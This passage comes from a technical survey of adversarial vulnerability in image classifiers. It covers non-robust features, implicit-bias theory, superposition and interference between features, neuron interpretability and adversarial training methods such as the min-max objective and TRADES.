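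The next-class version is the stricter test. All the dogs in its training set have the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would give real dogs that label too. On CIFAR-10, the network's answers matched these shifted labels on 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. It had learned mainly from the perturbations, even though the visible content predicted its training labels perfectly.

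When a robust network supplied the perturbations instead, the result reversed, with the new network matching the true labels on 5.8% of test images and the shifted labels on 65.5%. These perturbations evidently carried much less information about the target class, so the new network learned mainly from the visible content.

The experiment also offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will also reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. The architectures that then did better on real images were also, when trained ordinarily, fooled more often by adversarial examples built for the original ResNet-50.

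### The debate over the relabelling experiment

*Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, published comments on the paper with replies. One comment on the random-target version was that a perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of the robust features of cats, which a new network could learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect and found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy. This effect can't easily explain the next-class result, because there the robust features of the original image predict the wrong class much more strongly than any trace could predict the right one.

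Goh's other comment challenged the definition. In the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, Goh examined the principal directions of the data, which are the directions along which the images vary most, next most and so on. The fine-grained directions were both less useful and more fragile than the coarse ones, and none was clearly useful and non-robust. Goh then constructed such features in two ways:

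- Adding up many fragile directions, each only weakly related to the label, gave a single feature that was useful and still fragile. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.
- Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one also gave a feature that meets the definition. All its predictive power comes from the robust part, and all its fragility from the useless part.

If networks used only mixtures of a robust, useful part and a fragile, useless part, we would learn little about the data from adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows these mixtures but replied that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. An attack on such a mixture would change only the useless part. In the next-class training set, the robust part would still indicate the original class, and the new network would learn to associate it with the wrong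 label. It would then fail on real images, but the actual network classified 43.7% of them correctly. The reply is convincing for the features that drive this result, but the field still lacks a definition that separates these mixtures from fragile features that are themselves predictive.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed how to construct adversarial examples that exploit only the quirks of one classifier. They do not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues had not meant to claim that all of them do, and they pointed out that useful non-robust features are enough to keep ordinary networks vulnerable, whether or not there are other causes. Nakkiran's result also fits their account of transfer, since perturbations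 that carry no shared feature should not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of Nakkiran's kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

The relabelling experiment does not show what the fragile features respond to. They could be quirks of a dataset, such as a faint camera artefact that happens to occur with one class. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many fragile features respond to small parts of the patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. To check this, they trained networks on relabelled images, which should teach only fragile features, and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If fragile features were independent of robust ones,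 the networks would do no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random targets correctly classified 21% to 23% of the images rebuilt from robust networks, compared with 10% for guessing. Networks trained with a fixed permutation of the labels correctly classified 11% to 14%, even though any robust features they had learned should have pushed them below 10%. These results support the idea that robust and fragile features are entangled, but the permutation networks beat guessing by only a small margin, and the rebuilt images may contain traces of fragile features. The two sets of networks were also only 46.8% and 21.9% accurate on real images, lower than those of Ilyas and colleagues, so the strength of the relabelling effect seems to depend on the details of training.

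*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the view that non-robust features are as useful as the natural features of images. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. This standard is stricter than the original definition, which only requires a feature to predict a given label. A pattern could meet that definition and be worthless for any other purpose, and training on that label would still encourage a classifier to use it.

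### Clusters that a linear rule sums together

Experiments on photographs can't show whether an equally accurate but robust network exists, because nobody knows how accurate a robust CIFAR-10 classifier could be. Theorists therefore study artificial data for which they can construct a network that is both accurate and robust. If training on such data still produces a fragile network, the data alone don't make fragility unavoidable.

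In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) used data that fall into k clusters, each belonging entirely to one of two classes. In the simplest case, the clusters are very tight, and their centres μ₁, …, μₖ are vectors of length √d at right angles to one another, where d is the input dimension. By Pythagoras' theorem, any two centres are √(d + d) = √(2d) apart.

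A linear rule can classify these data by adding up the centres, each with the sign of its class:

g(x) = w·x, where w = (1/d) Σ yⱼμⱼ.

At the centre μᵣ, every term of the sum vanishes except its own, because the other centres are at right angles to it. What remains is yᵣ·d/d = yᵣ, so the rule gives every centre a score of +1 or −1 with the correct sign. The squared length of w is k·d/d² = k/d. The shortest change that brings the score to zero runs along w and has length

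1/‖w‖ = √(d/k).

With d = 3,072 and k = 100, the centres are 78 apart, but a change of just over 5.5 reverses the answer. This change moves the input by about 0.55 along each of the 100 centre directions, and each of these steps contributes a hundredth of the shift in the score, so small effects add up as they do over pixels. The score g also fits the definition of a non-robust feature. Its usefulness is 1, the maximum, and its fragility is ε√(k/d), so its robust usefulness is negative for any budget ε above √(d/k).

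A ReLU network can do much better by giving each cluster its own hidden unit, with weights 4μⱼ/d and a constant of −2. At its own centre, the unit's weighted sum is 4 − 2 = 2. At every other centre it is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. So near any one centre the network responds to only one direction, and an attacker needs a change of √d/2, or about 28, to bring the score to zero. Frei and colleagues proved that, for clusters with some spread and for large d, reversing the answer takes a change of more than √d/8.

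Training does not find this network. Frei and colleagues proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, produces a two-layer ReLU network that classifies new data accurately, but an input change of order √(d/k) can flip its predictions. The change runs along the same signed sum of centres. The result requires that each class contain a substantial share of the clusters and that training reach a low loss. It holds for any number of hidden units, so a wider network doesn't help. The same change, with its sign set by the class, works on almost every input and on every network that training could produce. Real adversarial perturbations also often work across images and models.

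The reason is that training favours small weights. Earlier theorems show that, once such a network fits its training data, gradient flow leads towards the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, or at least towards a stationary point of that minimisation problem. In a linear classifier, small weights also mean a large distance to the decision boundary, but in a ReLU network they need not.

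A rough calculation for the orthogonal clusters shows why. Suppose half the clusters belong to each class. If one hidden unit per class points along the sum of that class's centres, the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights is √(2k/d). With one unit per cluster and no constants, it is k/√d. For k = 100, the value is about seven times as large with separate units. Keeping the weights small therefore favours summing the clusters, which makes the network sensitive to all their directions at once. Gradient flow need not reach the solution with the smallest weights, but the proof covers every stationary point it might reach.

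Frei and colleagues extended *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022), which proved a similar result for training examples that are nearly orthogonal to each other. With m such examples in d dimensions, a single change of the order of √(d/m) reverses the trained network's answer on all of them, although a robust network exists. The theorem requires fewer training examples than input dimensions, or at least few examples with the smallest margin. In experiments, the same change also reversed almost all answers on much larger training sets. Frei and colleagues' cluster version allows far more training examples and also covers new inputs, but it still requires the number of clusters to be well below d and their centres to be nearly orthogonal. Real photographs are unlikely to have such a simple structure, and both theorems apply only to two-layer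 networks.

### An activation function that keeps clusters apart

If training tends to merge clusters, a different network design might prevent it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function and kept nearly the same data. Their polynomial ReLU raises the ordinary ReLU output to a power p and divides it by ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹, where w is the unit's weight vector. For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by cosᵖ⁻¹ of the angle between the input and w, so the unit responds much less to inputs at a large angle to w.

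This matters early in training, when the weights are still tiny and mainly change direction. Each unit turns towards a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it, with examples of one class attracting it and those of the other repelling it. With an ordinary ReLU (p = 1), all these examples have equal weight, so the unit turns towards the average of a class. With p = 3, each example's weight is proportional to the squared cosine. If a unit has a cosine of 0.6 with one cluster and 0.3 with another, examples in the closer cluster get four times the weight, so the unit tends to end up pointing at a single cluster.

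Min and Vidal placed the cluster centres at distance 1 from the origin. A classifier built from class averages fails at a change of about 1/√k, while one built from separate clusters withstands changes up to about √2/2, half the distance between centres. When scaled to the earlier example, with d = 3,072 and k = 100, these distances are 5.5 and 39.

They proved these limits for the two classifiers, but only conjectured that training produces those classifiers. Their proofs about training cover how the units turn early in training, on a simplified dataset that contains just the cluster centres. In simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, trained networks came close to the predicted classifiers for both p = 1 and p = 3.

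The change also helped on real data. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, so each digit formed a natural cluster within its class. Networks with higher p were more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suspect it comes from more varied hidden activations. They found a similar improvement on Caltech256, a set of object photographs that they sorted into ten arbitrary groups. A fixed, pre-trained network had first turned each of these photographs into a list of features. Neither test shows that the activation would make a deep network robust when trained from scratch on photographs.

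### Weak features that occur in many places

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, built their data with separate robust and non-robust features of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described, which the cluster model lacks. Each artificial image consists of many patches. A few contain a strong feature of the image's class, like a cat's ears. The others contain a weak feature of the same class, which looks like noise to a person but occurs almost everywhere, as a texture might.

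Li and Li analysed a two-layer network that applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the outputs. Its activation function grows with the cube of its input near zero, where training begins. The initial pull of the gradient towards a feature is therefore roughly proportional to the sum, over patches, of the cube of the feature's strength. If one patch contains a feature of strength 3 and 200 patches contain a feature of strength 1, the sums are 27 and 200, so the gradient pulls harder towards the weak feature because it is so common. They proved that, when the imbalance is large enough, ordinary training learns mainly the weak features, and an attacker can reverse the network's answer by replacing them with the weak features of another class.

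During adversarial training, the attack can cancel much of the weak feature in each patch because the budget is about as large as the feature, but the strong feature loses little of its strength. The weak features therefore no longer predict the label reliably, and the gradient shifts towards the strong ones. Li and Li proved that adversarial training with a one-step attack suppresses the weak features, strengthens the strong ones and makes the network robust. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, support this account. The theorem assumes that weak features are far more widespread than strong ones. This is plausible for textures, but Li and Li built it into their data rather than deriving it from photographs.

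### Small mixtures that build up in each unit

Fragility can also arise when every feature in the data is robust. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies inputs that each combine a small number s of patterns, plus noise. The patterns come from a set of d, M₁ to M_d, all at right angles to each other. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. An ideal hidden unit would activate only when one particular pattern is present.

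Ordinary training comes close to this. After training, a typical unit's weights are approximately

Mⱼ + (s/d) Σ cᵢMᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other patterns and cᵢ is the weight of pattern i in the labelling rule. Allen-Zhu and Li call the added part a dense mixture. Each of its terms is tiny, and an ordinary input contains so few patterns that the mixture hardly affects the unit's output. An attacker, however, can add a little of every pattern at once. For a change and an input of equal length, the change moves the mixture's response about √d times as much, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, that is a factor of 100.

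The mixture forms because gradient descent responds to local correlations. The sum of all patterns, weighted as in the labelling rule, is always correlated with the label to some degree, so each training step adds a little of it to every active unit. Ordinary training does not remove it later, because it does almost no harm on clean data. Overfitting is not the cause, since the theorem holds even with unlimited training data. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is not the cause either, because the patterns in this model do not overlap.

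Adversarial training exposes the mixtures, because attacked images contain the dense combinations that clean images lack. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that it then removes the mixtures, a process they call feature purification, while leaving most of each unit's weights unchanged. They also proved that the resulting network withstands any ℓ2 change up to a radius at which the original network fails on almost every input.

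The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, a ResNet-34 had clean accuracy above 80% but no robust accuracy. Adversarial training then raised its robust accuracy above 42%, while clean accuracy stayed above 65%. For most units, the weights before and after adversarial training pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of roughly 0.8 or more, but had little in common with the random initial weights.

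This differs from Li and Li's account, in which adversarial training shifts a network from one set of features to another. Their data contain separate fragile features that a network can drop, while in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the fragile part is a small impurity in otherwise sound features. A real network could contain both kinds of fragility. In either case, the outcome depends on the data as well as on gradient descent. Allen-Zhu and Li note that on simpler data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with a linear labelling rule, ordinary training already gives the best possible robust accuracy.

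## Interference between features that share dimensions

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the patterns are at right angles to one another, so they mix only because training adds a little of each to the same unit. Many real networks have too few dimensions to keep all their features at right angles. The features have to overlap, so activating one also slightly activates others.

A layer with d units has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more than d features if their directions are only nearly at right angles, which researchers call superposition. This works on ordinary inputs because features are usually sparse, meaning any one picture activates only a few of them. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, which separates the 1,000 classes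 of ImageNet with a last layer of 512 units.

### The readout formula

Suppose that feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, so that the layer's activations are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), where the sum covers every feature i other than j.

The reading for feature j is its own activation plus interference, which is the sum of all the other features' activations, each multiplied by that feature's overlap with feature j. If all the feature directions are at right angles, the interference is zero.

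A target feature might overlap by 0.1 with each of 40 others. In an ordinary picture, one of the 40 might be active at strength 1, which raises the target's reading by 0.1. The network can remove this error by subtracting a constant, say 0.15, before the ReLU. An attacker who increases each of the 40 features by only 0.05 raises the target's reading by 40 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.2, which exceeds the constant.

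How much the overlaps matter depends on the attacker's budget. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing the target directly raises its reading by 0.05, and changing the other 40 features as well raises it by 0.25. The changes to those 40 have a Euclidean length of 0.32. With an ℓ2 budget of that size, the attacker could raise the target's reading by 0.32 directly, and the best combination of all 41 features would raise it by only 0.37. As in the linear account, many small contributions add up, and they matter most when the budget limits each feature's change separately.

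A network cannot make all the overlaps negligible. For M directions in d dimensions, the root mean square overlap is at least √((M − d)/(d(M − 1))). This minimum is 0.03 for 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions and 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

### Toy models with adjustable superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) were the first to link interference to adversarial attacks. They trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them, and showed that an attacker could exploit the overlaps between features.

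Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a version with 100 features and 20 hidden units. The network computes h = Wx, reconstructs the input as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), and is trained to minimise the squared error. Each represented feature has a weight vector of length about 1, and each ignored feature has a weight vector of length near 0. Dividing the sum of the squared weights by 20 therefore gives the number of represented features per dimension. A value above 1 means superposition.

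The researchers controlled superposition by varying how often features were active in the training data, since sparser features encourage more superposition. Across 30 models, this frequency ranged from 10% to 100% of inputs. They then attacked each model with a single gradient step aimed at maximizing the reconstruction error, with an ℓ2 length 10% of the average input's. Models with more features per dimension were more vulnerable. The researchers repeated the test with the attacks of Elhage and colleagues, which they calculated from the weights to distort one output feature as much as possible. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

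Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the models differ in more than superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should work against their result, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs and leave an attacker fewer paths through the network.

Gorton and Lewis also found the reverse effect. When they trained the models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, the models became less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity. In a pair of models they compared in detail, the average overlap was about twice as large without adversarial training.

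Vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped where training had arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. One feature in such a pair pushes the other's reading below zero, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which may be why this arrangement is safer.

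Superposition lets a network behave like a larger one. If it is also a main cause of fragility, making a network robust unavoidably reduces how much it can represent. Gorton and Lewis suggest that this is one reason adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Their toy models reconstruct inputs rather than classify them, so they cannot show how much accuracy would be lost.

### An indirect test on ImageNet networks

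Nobody can count the features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis instead measured how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. If a layer contains more overlapping features, a dictionary of fixed size should rebuild its activations less accurately.

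Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with versions that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis conclude that adversarial training reduced superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation. But the robust networks' activations may instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild even if none of the features overlapped.

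Attacked images also activated more dictionary features than clean ones. In the last group of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 after a one-step attack and 351 after PGD. This fits the idea that attacks work by slightly changing many features at once. It is weak evidence for superposition specifically, because any attack that produces unusual activations could have the same effect on a dictionary learned from ordinary images.

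The ResNet-18 test measures only how robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not measure how much of the network's fragility superposition causes.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a classification task in which they could calculate the best attack. Each input lists some evidence for each of k classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computes a score for each class.

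To see how this compression creates adversarial examples, suppose four classes share two dimensions, with A pointing opposite to C, and B opposite to D. If a, b, c and d are the amounts of evidence for each class, the score for A is a − c and the score for B is b − d. This works well on sparse data, because opposite classes seldom both have evidence. With a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and no evidence for the others, the network correctly chooses A. If an attacker raises c to 0.15, A still has the most evidence, but its score drops to 0.45 and the network chooses B. If each class had its own dimension, the score for A would be a, and changing c would not affect it.

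In general, let E be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the direction from which the network reads the score of class c. A change δ raises the score of a target class t relative to the source class s by

(w_t − w_s)·Eδ.

For a given ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ is parallel to Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the compressed evidence for each class c pointed in nearly the same direction as w_c, the direction the network used to read that class. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class c in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). If the class directions did not overlap, this change would be zero for every class except s and t.

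Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random changes, it was about zero. The close match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not the classes overlap.

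Experiments that change the amount of overlap give stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned separate directions, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the researchers kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

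The attacks fail completely at m = k partly because of the task. The true label follows an exact rule that a network with one dimension per class can learn. Once the network has learned it, any change to the input that reverses the network's answer also changes the true label. A photo classifier has no such rule to learn, so removing the overlaps between classes would not make it perfectly robust.

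### Why attacks transfer between models

The best attack depends only on how the feature directions lie relative to one another. Rotating them all together doesn't change how much any two overlap, so two networks with the same arrangement have the same best attacks even if their weights are quite different.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on three kinds of data, using 45 pairs of networks for each, with different random starting weights. When the evidence for different classes was independent, training produced a different arrangement each time, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, so that neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

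Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to the data, but they explain it by fragile features that different networks all learn. Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input. Under that definition, a reading that includes interference is also a feature, and may well be a fragile one.

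They differ more on the relabelling experiment, in which a network trained only on attacked, wrongly labelled images learned to classify unaltered images. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features, from which the new network can learn. This would require the combination that imitates a cat in one network to also help identify real cats. That is plausible if the features of similar classes overlap most, but Gorton and Lewis did not test their explanation.

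### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small square patches, on four sets of photographs. They inserted a layer with between 0.2 and 1 dimensions per class just before the class scores. For each successful attack at 2/255, they calculated how strongly the changed pixels pushed towards each class and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the source and target classes, where agreement is automatic.

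For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", roughly as predicted from the overlaps between classes. The table gives the average size of these overlaps and the average correlation between predicted and actual effects.

| Dimensions per class | CIFAR-10: overlap | CIFAR-10: correlation | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: overlap | CIFAR-100: correlation | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy |
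|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 66.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.12 | 0.48 | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.34 | 70.2% |

On the other two datasets, the correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened, from 0.83 to 0.18 on STL-10 and from 0.52 to 0.33 on Tiny ImageNet. A narrow layer makes a high correlation easier to get. With two dimensions for ten classes, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so any attack has to affect the other classes in a fairly predictable way.

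A network can end up with a narrow layer even if nobody builds one in. In transformers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced that number to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe how an attack's effects spread over the classes, not how small a change can fool the network. Attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 with ten dimensions for ten classes, where the overlaps were small and explained little. The ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked had zero robust accuracy at 8/255, and the standard design has 512 units in its last layer for ten classes. Crowding among the class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main problem on CIFAR-10, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and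 colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

### Whether adversarial training drops fragile features

Adversarial training reduces superposition in Gorton and Lewis's toy models, but their results don't show why. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network drops non-robust features during this training and so has fewer features to fit into the same space. Non-robust features predict well on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse them.

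Elimadi used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if its weight vector was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, which Elimadi had chosen from the range where the difference appears. At lower sparsity both kinds of model dropped most features, and at very high sparsity both kept them all.

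In a second experiment, Elimadi labelled 30 features robust in advance, with values of up to 6.0, and the other 70 non-robust, with values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

This result partly follows from the setup. The non-robust features were 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so ignoring one adds about 900 times less squared error than ignoring a strong one. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, which the strong features largely determine. Based on Elimadi's published recipe for the data, that budget is roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could take. An attacker could therefore completely overwhelm any weak feature, and a model trained to withstand such attacks gains almost nothing by representing it. The experiment shows that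 adversarial training discards features much smaller than the budget. The relabelling experiment suggests that real fragile features may be more useful and harder to give up.

On Elimadi's account, adversarial training makes a network robust by dropping fragile features, and lower superposition is a side effect. If that is right, the falls in superposition that Gorton and Lewis measured after adversarial training, in toy models and in ResNet-18, do not show that overlap between features caused the fragility. Experiments that change superposition and then measure robustness are better evidence that it did, but so far they have used only artificial data.

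### How mixed individual neurons are

Interest in superposition grew partly because some neurons, the individual units of a network, seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, since a network with more features than neurons might represent unrelated features with the same neurons.

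In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind this early evidence, rejected that explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. Cammarata blames most of InceptionV1's confusing later neurons on flaws in its architecture and on poor tools for studying them. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

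The language-model results support the same conclusion. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function and another 7% had two related ones. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron fired for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

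Other researchers dispute how far these results go. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) also provides contrary evidence: sparse autoencoders applied to InceptionV1's early layers revealed curve detectors that did not show up in any individual neuron. The autoencoders also split some mixed neurons into clearer parts.

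### What clean neurons imply for attacks on image classifiers

Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, points out that neurons can respond to several features without any superposition. If two features are at right angles but each is spread over the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.

Features can interfere even when every neuron has a single clear meaning. Each block of a transformer contains a wide layer of neurons that write their results into the residual stream, a smaller set of numbers that later layers read. In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, 1,536 neurons per block write into 384 dimensions. Their output directions cannot all be at right angles, and the root mean square overlap would be at least 0.04 even if each neuron had only one meaning. In *I don't expect superposition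 in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this combination in language models, with little superposition among the neurons and much more in the residual stream. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) note that even the features in a perfect list would interfere when a network passes them through so few dimensions.

Studies of neurons also mostly describe strong activations on ordinary inputs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of a language model's neuron activations for each input, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations evidently matter little for ordinary text, but an attacker can push many of them in a harmful direction at once, as in the example of 40 small nudges.

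Most of this evidence comes from language models, so its percentages can't be applied to image classifiers. Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is more relevant. It weakens the case that image networks routinely pack unrelated features together, and so also weakens Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. It doesn't show how easily a small change to the pixels can activate a V-shape detector, since a neuron can respond to one clear feature and still be fragile. Attacking the improved InceptionV1 would help test Gorton and Lewis's suggestion. If it is as easy to fool as the original, mixed neurons in the later layers cannot explain much of the original's fragility.

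## Adversarial training: the method, its effect on features and its limits

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network robust, and it produced most of the robust networks described so far. The network trains on the most damaging version of each image that an attack can find within the budget, rather than on the original image. This takes much more computing and data than ordinary training. Even a network trained on 500 million images misclassifies about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 test images.

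### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image. In practice, PGD approximates this maximum, and one training step works as follows.

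1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Attack each image with PGD, typically for ten steps from a random starting point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small distance against it.

The next training step computes new perturbations against the updated network. Step 4 treats the perturbations as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

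They also found that very small MNIST networks trained against PGD gave every image the same class, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. A robust network has to keep a box of possible images around each example on the correct side of the decision boundary, which requires a more complicated boundary than separating the examples alone.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured computation in forward passes, which are single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the scores and two for the gradient. An attack step takes about two, because it needs the gradient only for the pixels, so ten attack steps take 20. TRADES, the variant they used, takes another seven, for a total of 27, or nine times an ordinary step.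 If the attack steps were followed by an ordinary training step instead, the total would be 23, or nearly eight times.

Single-step attacks require much less compute but risk catastrophic overfitting, which clean accuracy does not reveal. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network that had collapsed at 12/255 still had 80.2% clean accuracy.

### TRADES

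A robust network can fail on an image in two ways. It may misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but change its answer under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its measured boundary error was 41.5%.

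TRADES gives each part its own term in the training objective:

min over θ of E[L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ))].

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. It does not use the label, so it also works with unlabelled images. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. For two classes, they proved that a sum of this form bounds how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. That proof does not cover the extension to ten or more classes.

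They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with twenty steps of PGD at about 8/255. The last column is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 31.1% |

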